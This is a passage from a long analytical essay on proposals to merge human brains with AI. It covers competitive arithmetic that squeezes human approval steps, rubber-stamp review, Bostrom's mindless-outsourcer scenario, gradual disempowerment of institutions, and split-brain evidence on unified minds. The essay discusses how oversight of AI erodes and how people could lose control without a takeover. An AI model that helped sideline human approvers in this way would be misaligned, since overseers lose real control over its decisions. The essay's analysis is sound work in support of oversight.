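An AI that aims to be right as often as possible would therefore give her A. Her signal would override the AI's prediction only if it were more reliable, which here means right more than 95 per cent of the time. This is a better argument for a high-quality connection than the hope of keeping pace with machines. As AI gets better at predicting people, people will need clearer signals to contradict it, or a rule that it must ask them whenever their signal and its prediction disagree.

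### Phoenix and the cell that ate another

Phoenix's TED talk was about pressure from colleagues. "Someone you work with will get it first," he said of the brain chip, in the Politico article that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. He said others would eventually follow because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with". TED's summary of the day's talks, *Bold ideas, big stakes* (2026), also reports his view that an AI kept separate from people is a replacement for them that gets better and cheaper every week. Many investors seem to agree. Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes a widespread expectation in Silicon Valley that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains.

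Phoenix compares the merger to an event about two billion years ago, when one cell took in another and the pair gave rise to complex life. His advice in *Why humans should merge with AI* is to "eat the AI", which casts humans as the cell that took in the other.

The biology is less encouraging than the slogan. Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in human cells, descend from a bacterium that another cell swallowed. They have kept only 37 genes. The cell's nucleus now holds the instructions for nearly all of the thousand or more proteins they use, so one partner gradually took over most of the other's functions. In a merger with AI, the part that keeps improving is the most likely to take over functions, so the brain could end up in the mitochondrion's position regardless of which one absorbed the other.

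Mitochondria have nevertheless lasted an extremely long time, because most complex cells cannot live without them. But in 2016 the biologist Anna Karnkowska and her colleagues described *Monocercomonoides*, a microbe from the gut of a chinchilla, that has no mitochondria. Its ancestors had mitochondria, which became dispensable once something else could do their work. The microbe gets its energy in another way, and it seems to have acquired bacterial genes that do the other essential job of mitochondria, assembling the iron-sulphur clusters that many proteins need.

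### Why a slow step costs more as AI gets faster

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a program helps less and less if another part stays slow. The same is true of people who work with AI. Suppose a construction firm needs 100 hours to prepare a bid for a contract. An AI can speed up 95 of those hours, but a woman at the firm has to spend the other 5 reading the draft, settling the price and approving the result. If the AI does its part *s* times faster than before, the whole job speeds up by:

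*total speed-up = 1 / (0.05 + 0.95/s)*

| AI's speed-up | Time with the woman | Time for AI alone | Total speed-up with the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 hours | 10 hours | 6.9 |
| 100 | 5.95 hours | 1 hour | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 hours | 6 minutes | 19.6 |

However fast the AI becomes, the overall speedup can never reach 20 times, because her 5 hours remain. A firm that leaves everything to the AI has no such limit. If the AI speeds up its work by a factor of *s*, the bid takes 0.05*s* + 0.95 times as long with her as without her. That is about 1.5 times as long when *s* is 10, 6 times when *s* is 100 and 51 times when *s* is 1,000. When *s* is 1,000, her 5 per cent of the original work takes up 98 per cent of the time.

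Her manager's best way to save time also changes as the AI gets faster. When the AI is 10 times faster than people, making it 10 times faster again saves about eight and a half hours per bid, while giving it half of the woman's work saves just over two. When the AI is 1,000 times faster, the same improvement saves only 5 minutes, while giving it half of her work saves two and a half hours. A firm that starts by buying better AI will therefore eventually look for ways to reduce her share of the work.

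If she merges, the implant saves her the time she spends reading from a screen and typing, which cuts her part of each bid from 5 hours to 3. She still needs 3 hours to decide, because human thought is slow even without a keyboard. With the AI 1,000 times faster than people, each bid now takes her about 3.1 hours, while her unmerged colleagues need 5.1, so Phoenix is right that they will find her hard to compete with.

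But a merged rival who lets his AI part set the price without consulting his brain finishes in 6 minutes. Merging made her less than twice as fast, and leaving her brain out would make her about 31 times faster again. Competition persuaded her to have the operation, and it now gives her a much stronger reason to stop using her brain, the part of herself she had hoped to save. The rival's colleagues could say of him what Phoenix said of the first person with a chip.

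The calculation assumes that the AI can do her 5 hours of work as well as she can. If her judgement about prices wins contracts that the AI would lose, the firm has a good reason to wait for her. Speed may also be worth nothing, because a bid due on Friday earns no more for being ready on Monday, and the AI can prepare another bid while she considers the first. In that case the firm pays her wages but doesn't lose contracts through delay, although her wages look larger next to the cost of the AI's work as that work gets cheaper.

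People have already stopped approving individual decisions where speed decides who wins. Stock-trading programs buy and sell in far less than a second, so no trader could check each order. Instead, traders choose the strategy, set limits in advance and keep a way to switch the program off. In August 2012, faulty software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes. Its staff still had authority over the program, but they took too long to work out what it was doing.

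### When people mostly supervise

A company could also hand over only part of its work. Suppose an AI developer lets its own model lead a quarter of its research, with people supervising, and leaves the rest to its staff. Even if that quarter took no time, supervision included, the research as a whole would be only 1 / 0.75, or about 1.33, times as fast as before. The model would probably speed up much of the rest too, and as it did, human supervision would take up a larger share of the remaining time, like the 5 hours in the construction firm.

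Code review is one place where competition is likely to put pressure on the human share of the work. Software companies usually have a second programmer read a change before it goes into a product. Suppose a team produces 5 changes a day and a reviewer needs 20 minutes for each, so she finishes in under two hours. If AI raises the number to 50, she needs almost 17 hours a day. The team can hire more reviewers or let the changes pile up, but either way it gives up some of what it gained from the AI. It can also let her skim the changes or have another AI read them for her. Both options get changes approved faster, but she knows less about what she has approved.

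### Bostrom's mindless outsourcers

Bostrom described where such choices might lead in his 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution*. He disputed the comforting idea that evolution tends towards beings of greater value. In one of his scenarios, people have become uploads, minds that run as software, and can buy mental skills from specialists. An upload doesn't need to know arithmetic if a company rents out a better arithmetic module. It can also rent a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to examine its goals and manage its life accordingly.

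Some uploads might prefer to do their own thinking. Bostrom compares them to hobbyists who grow vegetables or knit cardigans, and expects more efficient competitors to displace them over time. Each decision to hire a module would seem sensible to the upload making it. But if neither the modules nor the larger systems built from them are conscious, the result could be a rich and technologically advanced civilisation with nobody in it to benefit.

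Bostrom's uploads stop using abilities they already have, whereas Ruth's brain kept everything it had and was diluted only because the system around it grew. Both could happen to a merged person. She could first add an AI that is good at languages and then stop bothering to find her own words.

Bostrom also imagined a future in which conscious beings survive but have no fun. Humour, music, dancing and long conversations take time, and they may have evolved partly because they showed other people that someone was healthy and clever. Beings that could prove their abilities more easily might drop these pleasures and work instead. In a merged mind, the brain could then remain conscious and useful but have a poor life, and if it survived because it was productive, it would no longer be safe once it stopped being productive.

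He presented these outcomes as possible rather than likely, and a biological brain may be harder to replace piece by piece than an upload. The same brain cells take part in many tasks, so nobody can swap out only the part of a living brain that does arithmetic. A competitor would therefore tend to bypass the brain rather than dismantle it. The bypassed brain might go on enjoying music for decades while the AI part did the work.

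### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the problem from individuals to institutions. Economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they depended on people. A factory owner had to attract workers, a government needed taxpayers and soldiers, and a song spread only if people sang it. Once AI can fill all these roles more cheaply, institutions could keep growing while responding less and less to what humans want, even if no AI rebels or seizes power.

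Kulveit and his colleagues compare this with countries that depend on oil revenue. A government funded by oil instead of taxes on its citizens' wages has less reason to educate those citizens or listen to them. They also argue that when people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to resist losing it in another. People who no longer earn much have less money to influence politics, and politicians who no longer depend on them have less reason to protect their incomes.

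Merged people would still be workers, taxpayers and soldiers, but filling these roles may not preserve their influence over the institutions that rely on them. A government that depends on merged taxpayers may depend only on the AI parts that earn the money. If those parts could earn it without the brains attached, people would gain no leverage by threatening to withdraw their brains. To keep their influence, they would have to make sure that the AI parts stopped working when their owners objected.

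The argument is easier to accept as a description of pressure than as a forecast, because oil has not had the same effect everywhere. Norway was a democracy with strong institutions before it found oil, and it has remained one. The order of events therefore matters, and people who want to protect their influence would do well to write the rules while institutions still depend on people.

### When a brain is cheap to keep

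This doesn't mean that the human share must fall to zero. A brain runs on about 20 watts, less than many older light bulbs. The construction firm's main expense came from waiting for the woman's brain, so someone who doesn't have to wait for a brain may be willing to keep it supplied with energy.

Suppose a merged man owns $10 million, which his AI part invests at a return of 10 per cent a year. Food, housing and everything else his body needs cost $40,000 a year. A rival starts with the same fortune and has no body to support. If *W* is the starting fortune, *r* the return and *c* the yearly upkeep, the man's wealth as a proportion of his rival's eventually approaches:

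*1 − c / (rW) = 1 − 40,000 / (0.10 × 10,000,000) = 0.96*

He falls behind by 4 per cent and no further, because his upkeep stays the same while both fortunes grow. Competition would take a very long time to eliminate someone with a disadvantage that small. He also doesn't need a job, so it doesn't matter to him whether his brain could get one.

The result depends on how much capital he starts with. With $400,000, his returns would exactly cover his upkeep, and with less, he would eventually run out of money. Even a million dollars would last less than 28 years if machines bid up the cost of land and energy so that his upkeep rose by 10 per cent a year, as fast as his investments. Merged people could live on capital in an economy that no longer needed their work, but only if they owned enough capital early on and someone enforced their property rights.

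Such a man might also keep some control over his money, as well as a comfortable life. If he had to approve every trade, the delay would ruin him. If he stopped everything for 5 hours once a year to decide what his money was for, he would lose less than 0.06 per cent of the year. Frequent human decisions are a much greater competitive disadvantage than rare ones, so competition may leave people with a few broad choices while removing the many small ones. He would still set the goal, but he would have to judge a whole year's activity in an afternoon, and he might not understand enough of it to notice that anything had gone wrong.

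### Laws that require a person

A law can remove the disadvantage of waiting for a human by making every competitor wait. If all construction firms have to let a person spend 5 hours on each bid, no firm loses a contract for doing so. British law already requires every company to have at least one human director. Legislators could go further and require a human owner for every AI system that holds property, or a human approver for large payments. A person could then be indispensable to a merged system even if the AI part surpassed her at everything.

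But the law might preserve only the approver's signature, like that of the doctor who signs AI reports too quickly to check them. A firm under pressure will look for the quickest approval that satisfies a court. To protect real control, legislators would have to specify how much time approvers get, what they must be able to see, and that they cannot be fired for refusing. These conditions are harder to inspect than a signature.

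A country that passes such a law also puts its firms at a disadvantage to foreign competitors. In the construction example, firms in a country without the law would be 1.5 times as fast when AI is 10 times faster than people, and 51 times as fast when it is 1,000 times faster. The temptation to repeal the law therefore grows as AI gets faster. Chess organisers protected human players by banning engines, but they could enforce the ban by searching everyone who entered the hall, and a country has no such control over firms abroad.

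### Coordination between states, and Russell's objection

Bostrom concluded in 2004 that, under some conditions, only global coordination could stop competition from eliminating what people value. He used "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, which could be a democratic world government. A singleton could tax the beings that sacrificed everything to efficiency and support those that still had lives worth living, but it would have to act before the efficient ones became too powerful to tax.

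Altman's essay also ends with a call for worldwide coordination, although he says earlier that the progress he describes probably cannot be stopped. These positions are consistent only if governments can steer the technology without stopping it. The newsletter Hyperdimensional, which expects an "accelerated fusion of man and machine", warns that limits on AI would require an unprecedented degree of government surveillance and coercion. This is a serious drawback, and it would apply to rules about merged minds too, because inspectors might have to examine a person's brain to find out whether it had really approved a decision.

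That difficulty strengthens an objection from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he responds to the proposal to merge by saying that if people need brain surgery just to survive the threat from their own technology, they have perhaps already made a mistake. He would rather change the technology, and argues for machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them.

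Supporters of merging can reply that the mistake may be impossible to avoid, since one country might restrain its AI companies and then find that another has not. But merged people would need a similar agreement to keep their brains involved, and it would be harder to enforce. Today fairly few companies train the most capable AI systems, in data centres visible from the air. After a merger, inspectors would have to watch millions of people, each of whom could gain an advantage by secretly leaving her brain out of her decisions.

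Russell objects to surgery that people need in order to survive. His objection does not apply to a paralysed man who wants to speak to his wife, or to Blania's wish for a wider experience of the world. Someone with Blania's motive could also wait until the devices were safe, as long as her colleagues were not already getting them.

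## Sutskever's part-AI people and the sharing of understanding

Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, came to the idea of merging for a different reason than Altman. When he spoke to Patel in November 2025, he was worried about people whose AI serves them loyally and well, not about rivals with brain chips.

### An AI that does all the participating

Patel had asked how a world with many very powerful AIs could stay safe. For the near term, Sutskever hoped that the first such systems would care about sentient life and that everyone might receive a high income. But he did not expect any arrangement to last, because political structures work for a while and then stop working. One long-run option is to give each person an AI that does their bidding. The AI earns money for the person, argues for their interests in politics and writes them a little report, and the person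 answers, "Great, keep it up." Sutskever objected that the person "is no longer a participant", which he considered a precarious position.

Sutskever introduced his alternative by saying, "I don't like this solution, but it is a solution." People could become part AI through "some kind of Neuralink++". A person would then understand whatever the AI understood, because the understanding would be "transmitted wholesale". She would also be fully involved in any situation the AI was in. He spent only a few sentences on the idea and did not explain what he disliked about it.

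Under Musk's proposal, people only supply the goals. Sutskever starts from a case in which this has already worked. Suppose Joan owns a bakery on a main road, and the town plans a bypass. She tells her AI that she wants the bakery to survive. It studies the plans, forecasts the effect on her trade and persuades the council to add a slip road, and the bakery survives. But if the AI had given up something else she cared about in return, or if the council later changed how it makes decisions, she would not know enough to notice.

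Many people already live this way without much anxiety. Few pensioners know which shares their pension fund holds, but they can rely on auditors, regulators and courts, whose staff understand finance better. Sutskever's worry is more serious if auditors and regulators have also handed their work to AI and reply to its reports with "keep it up".

### Knowing, following and checking

Joan could understand the forecast to different degrees. She might know only the conclusion, that she would lose a fifth of her customers to the bypass, and still be able to repeat it and act on it. With more explanation, she could follow the reasons: passing drivers make up 30 per cent of her customers, and two thirds of them would take the bypass, so she would lose 20 per cent.

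If she could also produce and check such a forecast, she might notice that the AI had counted customers in August, when the road is full of tourists. In winter, passing drivers make up only 15 per cent of her customers, so she would lose a tenth of them. This last ability would let her help the AI as well as learn from it.

In 2009 the philosopher Alison Hills described understanding why something is true as a set of abilities, including following someone else's explanation, putting it in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. By this standard, Joan understands the forecast if she can work out what would happen if only lorries used the bypass.

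Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some patience, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 times 97 is 8,051. Joan might therefore be able to check some conclusions that she could never have reached. Other conclusions have no short check. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any flat map, their computer went through well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians could follow the proof's strategy, but they had to trust that the computer had checked the cases correctly.

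Unlike a written report, a direct connection to the brain would risk producing the feeling of understanding without any of these abilities. Some people with epilepsy feel overwhelming certainty during a seizure, although they have learned nothing. If an implant caused that feeling whenever the AI reached a conclusion, Joan would be sure about the slip road but unable to say why.

The AI's understanding might also be less worth having than its results suggest. Sutskever told Patel that a teenager has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but knows it "much more deeply". He compared the models of 2025 to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A classmate who did well after 100 hours would probably have the better career. Sutskever hopes to build systems that learn more like the classmate. Until someone does,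 transferring all of the AI's understanding could leave Joan with many techniques that fail in unfamiliar situations.

### What an implant would have to write

Copies of the same AI model could share what they learn fairly easily, because they have the same parts in the same arrangement. Patel pointed out that people can't merge their minds this way. Joan's idea of a bypass depends on connections her brain formed over her lifetime, and no AI has a matching set.

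Max Hodak, who co-founded Neuralink and now runs the brain-implant company Science Corporation, sees grounds for hope. In an interview transcribed as *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)* (2025), he cites findings that AI models with different designs and training data come to represent the world in similar ways. He thinks brains have arrived at these representations too. If he is right, software might learn to translate between an AI and a brain. But a general similarity could still lack most of the detail a translation needs, just as a map of one old city won't tell a driver where to turn in another, even if both have a market near the centre and factories by the river.

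PRIMA, the retinal implant made by Hodak's company, shows how hard it is to write to the brain. It is a chip two millimetres square that sits under the retina of people whose light-sensitive cells have died. Glasses with a camera send it images by infrared laser, and it stimulates the next layer of cells. Hodak says patients who could not recognise faces have been able to read again. He thinks this layer is the right place to stimulate because the eye has not yet compressed the signals from about 100 million cells into the 1.5 million fibres of the optic nerve. Nobody knows how to write the compressed version. Stimulating the brain's visual cortex directly produces flashes of light but no shapes.

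PRIMA therefore works by sending a crude picture to an early stage of visual processing and leaving the brain to interpret it. An implant that transmitted understanding would have to deliver the finished interpretation to a later stage, where scientists know much less about the neural code and people's brains probably differ more.

### Room for everything the AI knows

Even with a perfect translation, the AI's knowledge would have to fit into Joan's brain. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that an adult retains about a billion bits of what she has learned. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated that a language model can store about two bits of knowledge in each of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model with a trillion parameters could then hold:

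*2 × 10¹² bits / 10⁹ bits = 2,000 times as much as Landauer's adult*

The two estimates measure knowledge in different ways, so the ratio is very rough. The brain may also be able to store much more than people use. It has perhaps 100 trillion connections between cells, and Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015, from rat tissue, that each could store nearly 5 bits. Together they could hold more than 200 times the model's 2 trillion bits. But those connections already hold Joan's memories and skills, and nobody knows how to add large amounts of knowledge without damaging them. An AI that doubled in size eight times would exceed even this estimated capacity.

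Sending the data would take far less time than memorizing it. At the megabit per second that Musk hopes for, 2 trillion bits could be sent in 23 days. Landauer also estimated that people commit about two bits per second to long-term memory. At that rate, Joan would need more than 30,000 years to memorize the data.

Sutskever could reply that Joan doesn't need everything the AI knows, only what bears on her own affairs, which is a much smaller task. But one AI could be negotiating with the council, forty suppliers and an insurer in the same minute, and Joan would need more attention than one brain has to be fully involved in all of these.

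Engineers could deal with this in two ways. They could have the AI cut its understanding down until it fits in Joan's mind. She would then get a better version of the little report, and the AI would decide what to leave out. Or they could enlarge her mind until everything fits. Most of the understanding would then take place in the part they added, and Joan would be in the same position as Ruth after her 49 upgrades.

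Sutskever also said in the interview that he thought it would be useful to cap the power of the most powerful superintelligence, though he was not sure how to do it. A cap would help here because the AI would have less understanding to share, and a person would have a better chance of keeping up with it.

### Adding brain tissue, and Kitamura's limit on consent

If the natural brain is too small, one could try adding brain organoids, which are small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. In *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, Kitamura (2025) compares three ways for people to compete with advancing AI: a BCI connected to external machines, added organoids, or both. The comparison is a mathematical model with no experimental data.

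Kitamura asks how much processing a person can devote to giving genuine consent. With a BCI, the amount is:

*I = g(Φ, F), where F ≤ Φ*

Here Φ is the capacity of the natural brain, F is the flow of information between brain and machine, and g is an unspecified function that increases with both. The brain can't manage a flow greater than its own capacity, so I can never exceed g(Φ, Φ). The machine's power does not appear in that limit, and a better machine therefore doesn't raise it. If organoids add a capacity of Δ, the limit becomes:

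*g(Φ + Δ, Φ + Δ)*

Kitamura concludes that a person with organoids has no upper limit on consent, because Δ can keep growing. But larger organoids pose a greater risk to the user's identity, so Kitamura favours the combination, which needs less tissue for the same total capacity. In the accompanying scenario, AI grows exponentially and overtakes the natural brain, then the brain with a BCI. After that, only people with organoids can compete.

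The first inequality states Joan's difficulty neatly, since a faster machine would not let her weigh more considerations than her brain can handle. But it follows almost directly from Kitamura's assumption that the user's own brain must do whatever processing makes consent valid. That assumption rules out machines from the start, and it allows organoids only if the added tissue counts as the user's brain, which is far from obvious. If a company grew the tissue from a stranger's cells and trained it in a laboratory, Joan would have little reason to regard its judgements as more her own than a chip's.

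Kitamura also sets the identity risk of a BCI at zero, because the risk formula counts only the organoid's size. Yet Ruth's brain came to do less than 1 per cent of her total processing without any added tissue. If extra capacity threatens identity regardless of what it is made of, the combination is as risky as organoids alone, and the reason for preferring it no longer holds.

The claim that consent becomes unlimited doesn't follow either, because a function can keep increasing and still level off. If g(x, x) were x / (1 + x), it would be 0.5 when x is 1 and 0.99 when x is 99, and it would never reach 1. Only experiments could show whether more tissue would keep making people better at judging what they agree to. Organoids today are usually a few millimetres across, because cells in the middle of a larger one starve without a blood supply.

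Consent might not depend on the amount of processing. A patient can validly agree to an anaesthetic without knowing how it acts on nerve cells, as long as she knows the risks and the alternatives and is free to refuse. Joan could likewise validly consent to her AI handling matters she doesn't understand. Her consent would make the arrangement legitimate but leave her in the position Sutskever called precarious.

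### One subject or two in a divided brain

If engineers solved the problems of translation and capacity, so that the whole argument for the slip road ran through both Joan's brain and the AI, there might be one mind thinking it or two. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) defines subject unity as the condition in which all the experiences in a system belong to a single subject. The paper reviews the best-studied cases in which this unity is in doubt, those of people whose surgeons treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain.

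The left hemisphere usually controls speech and the right hand, and processes the right side of the visual field. The right hemisphere controls the left hand and processes the left side. When researchers flashed the word "Texas" in the left visual field of a patient known as Joe, he drew a cowboy hat with his left hand and had no idea why. In another experiment, they showed a digit to his right hemisphere. He guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until he said the right number. Although this looks like two people playing a guessing game, de Haan and colleagues point out that one person who knew the answer but had trouble saying it might behave the same way.

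Other findings suggest that only one person is present. Split-brain patients behave normally in company and report feeling unchanged after the operation. Most can't tell whether a picture on the left matches one on the right, but they can report, with either hand or in words, that something has appeared anywhere in view and where it appeared. De Haan and colleagues, some of whom have defended opposite sides of the dispute, agree that the evidence can't settle it and that the answer may lie between one subject and two.

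Theories of consciousness don't settle it either. *Visual integration across fixation*, a 2023 study of a split-brain patient, concludes that the conscious mind stays whole while automatic processing divides. But the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi wrote in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004) that each hemisphere has its own private experience. On his theory, a conscious subject is a set of parts that together integrate more information than they do separately, and cutting the callosum turns one such set into two.

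Tononi's collaborator Christof Koch has concluded that if engineers added connections between two people's brains one at a time, both people would remain until the combined system integrated more information than either brain alone. At that point a single new mind would replace them both. Proponents of the theory also argue that ordinary digital computers integrate almost no information, whatever program they run. If so, an AI on such hardware could never become part of Joan's experience, however well the connection worked.

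### How much connection is enough

A thin connection can be enough for two hemispheres to work together. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three patients with a completely severed callosum and a man, BT, whose surgeons had left about a centimetre of it at the back. They expected BT to combine what he saw on the two sides but not what he felt with his two hands. The other three patients showed the usual signs of disconnection, but BT showed none in any of the tests of vision, touch, language and copying patterns with blocks.

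The researchers illustrate disconnection with a patient who sees the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. He says he saw "dog", but he draws a fire with his left hand. Neither hemisphere combines the two words into "hot dog". The same could happen in a badly merged mind. Joan might know that her regulars come for the rye bread, and the AI might know that the bypass will delay the rye flour, but neither realises that the regulars are about to leave.

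BT's result is encouraging for mergers, but his two hemispheres had been fully connected for 22 years before the operation. The researchers first tested him almost six years after it, so his brain had time to reorganise. Even the remaining centimetre of his corpus callosum probably contains tens of millions of fibres, while a Neuralink implant has about a thousand electrodes. Bekir and colleagues measured functional unity, meaning that his behaviour showed no signs of disconnection. Two separate subjects would pass the same tests if they exchanged information well enough.

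### Krista and Tatiana Hogan

The closest thing to a natural merger of two brains is the case of Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born in October 2006 with their heads joined. A band of tissue connects their brains at the thalamus, which relays signals from nearly all the senses. According to a post on Oxford University Press's blog, written when the twins were four, one would laugh at a television programme only the other could see.

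*A Case of Shared Consciousness* (Cochrane, 2020) collects observers' reports, mostly from documentaries and newspapers, because no scientist had by then published a thorough first-hand study. With her eyes covered, Tatiana could describe what Krista was seeing. Krista disliked the taste of ketchup and would try to stop Tatiana from eating it. Brain scans described in one documentary suggested that Tatiana controlled three arms and a leg, and Krista three legs and an arm.

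Everyone around the twins still treats them as two people. They have different personalities and sometimes fight, and one can sleep while the other is awake. The Week's *A bond like no other* describes Krista looking at her mother and saying, "I am just me," and Tatiana immediately saying the same. When Tatiana landed on her bottom in a sledging accident, Krista said she had felt it but it had not hurt her.

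Cochrane thinks the twins are two subjects who probably share some experiences, especially pain. He means that a single pain belongs to both of them, not that Tatiana receives a copy of Krista's. He argues that the brain handles each aspect of an experience in one place and does not copy it to a central location to make it conscious. If Krista's brain does the early processing of a pain in her arm, and both twins draw on it, there is only one pain at that stage. Other philosophers hold that a signal becomes conscious only through wider activity in a brain. On their view, the twins might share the signal and each have her own pain. Cochrane replies that wider activity could make the signal conscious without copying it elsewhere, but accepts that no practical test or report from the twins could decide the matter directly.

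He also notes that one twin might understand a shared sensation while the other does not. This is a problem for Sutskever's proposal, which assumes that being inside a situation means understanding it. Even if the AI had experiences and Joan shared them, she might not understand them, just as someone can hear every sound in a lecture without knowing the language.

### Hodak's third hemisphere

Hodak wants to extend the single subject that most people take themselves to be. In the 2025 interview, he observes that each hemisphere handles half of the visual field, yet a person sees one scene. He thinks some unknown physics explains this, and that if scientists worked it out, they could add "a third hemisphere" and change where a person begins and ends. He considers it possible that researchers will make meaningful progress within ten years.

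His company, Science Corporation, is working on a richer physical connection. Its *Biohybrid neural interfaces* (2024) explains that anything pushed into the brain destroys some tissue. Losing 10,000 cells to record from 1,000 might be worth it for someone with a serious injury, but the damage would grow with the number of cells recorded. The company instead puts living neurons on the device and lets their fibres grow into the brain. Its first sensor for human patients is far smaller than a hemisphere. Financial Express' *Meet Max Hodak* (2026) reports that it is the size of a pea, rests on the surface of the brain and has 520 recording electrodes.

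The Hogan twins count against the idea that a good enough connection automatically creates one subject. Living tissue has joined their brains since before birth and carries sights, tastes and pain between them, but they still seem to be two people. BT's smaller-than-normal connection was apparently enough to keep his behaviour unified. The difference might lie in the number of fibres, which regions they connect, or whether the two sides share one body. Engineers building a third hemisphere would have to know which of these matters.

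### Otto's notebook and the extended mind

If the AI has no experiences, Joan is the only subject in the merger, but the AI might still be part of her mind. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued for the extended mind, the thesis that things outside the skull can belong to a person's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes there, just as Inga does after remembering it. Clark and Chalmers say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, and that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

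They thought a notebook had to meet certain conditions to count. Otto always has his with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he reads. He has also consciously accepted each entry at some point, although they were less sure that this was necessary. An implant could meet the first three conditions better than a notebook does. The fourth is harder to meet, because Joan's AI would hold many conclusions she had never considered.

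Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that being connected to a mind is not the same as being part of it. Joan's thinking constantly depends on her heart and affects it in turn, but her heart doesn't think. Clark has replied that the notebook counts because of the role it plays, and that he never meant connection alone to be enough. This answers the objection, but it also means that a high-bandwidth implant does not by itself make an AI part of someone, because that depends on what the AI does for her.

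The thesis also doesn't show that a person would share their AI's understanding, as Sutskever needs. Otto wrote the address himself and understands it when he reads it. If Joan's AI holds a thousand-page forecast, Clark and Chalmers might allow that she believes its conclusion, but this would not enable her to follow the reasoning.

Their argument can also be applied in reverse. If the AI runs the bakery and occasionally consults Joan's brain to find out what she likes, it uses her brain much as Otto uses his notebook. She would then be part of the AI's extended mind, as its record of her preferences.

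### What Joan might become

If Sutskever's plan worked as he describes it, Joan would be one enlarged subject. The case for the slip road would seem as obvious to her as the reason for putting yeast in bread, and she would notice the August figures herself. This would require both enough capacity and a unified consciousness. It also raises Ruth's question of whether the enlarged subject would still be the baker who agreed to the operation. If Koch is right about joining minds, she may not be.

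Joan might instead be one of two subjects sharing a body. The Hogan twins show that such a life is possible, but they are roughly equal in ability, and Joan's partner would be far more capable than she is. Still, business partners can both take part in a decision without becoming one mind. If Joan could follow the AI's main reasons, object to them and stop the deal, she would be a participant in the sense Sutskever cares about. An AI that explained itself well on a screen might let her do much of this without surgery, if she learned from the explanations and the AI waited for her.

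The worst outcome is that the AI makes Joan's decisions while she feels that she is making them. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a split-brain patient a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. From a set of pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel, to go with the snow. Asked why, he said that one needs a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His speaking hemisphere had not received the image of the snow, yet he gave this reason without any sign of doubt. Joan could invent reasons for the AI's decisions in the same way, and like the volunteers who thought they were moving a line with their minds, she would sincerely report being fully involved.

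Switching off the AI would not reveal which of these had happened, because Joan would be unable to explain the slip road whether she had been a passenger or an enlarged subject who had just lost most of her mind. It would be more informative to plant a mistake in the forecast while the connection was on and prevent the AI part from correcting it. If Joan never objected to planted mistakes, even ones she was capable of spotting, she would probably be receiving only conclusions. If she did object, she would have some real understanding, though the test couldn't show whether she and the AI were one subject or two.

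Someone would have to think of running that test. The woman who reads her AI's report can ask what it leaves out because she knows she is reading a report, whereas a passenger would have no reason to ask.

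## Experiments on learning with AI, which can build human understanding or bypass it

Joan might not need an implant if her AI could teach her what she needs to know about the bypass. Sutskever wants an implant to transmit understanding directly, but researchers have tested how much people can learn from a screen. Some of the world's best chess players seem to have learned ideas from a program far stronger than they are. School pupils with a chatbot solved more problems in class than pupils without one, but then did worse in the test.

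The American engineer Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, wanted computers to help people understand hard problems themselves. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he imagines an architect designing a house on a screen. The computer redraws the hillside as he digs into it, and calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6.30 on midsummer mornings. The architect makes each decision and sees its consequences. Engelbart thought people learn and act only in small steps, so a good tool breaks a large problem into steps they can take.

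In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, Carter and Nielsen (2017) contrast two uses of a computer. A person can ask it for the best move in a game of Go, which they call outsourcing cognition. This is substitution, which produces a result while bypassing the person's understanding or skill. A person can also learn new ways of thinking from a computer, much as mathematicians did from Descartes when he showed them how to turn geometry into algebra. This is augmentation, which leaves the person understanding more or able to do more.

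The same AI tool can build a user's understanding or bypass it. Carter and Nielsen describe a program, trained on more than 50,000 fonts, that makes any typeface bolder. It had learned a rule that designers use, to keep the enclosed space in a letter such as "A" open as the strokes thicken. Someone who experiments with the program might work out the rule and use it when drawing by hand, but someone who just wants a bold headline will get one without learning anything. Carter and Nielsen wanted future tools to make such rules explicit, and they offered this as an alternative to changing people's brains with neural interfaces.

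### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched it for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). This is the best case for augmentation so far, because the grandmasters were already among the strongest players in the world.

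AlphaZero uses a neural network to judge positions and a search to explore how the game might continue. The search produces a line of play that the program prefers and other lines that it rejects. The researchers assumed that some concept explained the preference, and that the concept corresponded to a direction, *v*, in the network's internal numbers, *z*. They looked for a direction that satisfied:

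*v · z(chosen line) ≥ v · z(rejected line)*

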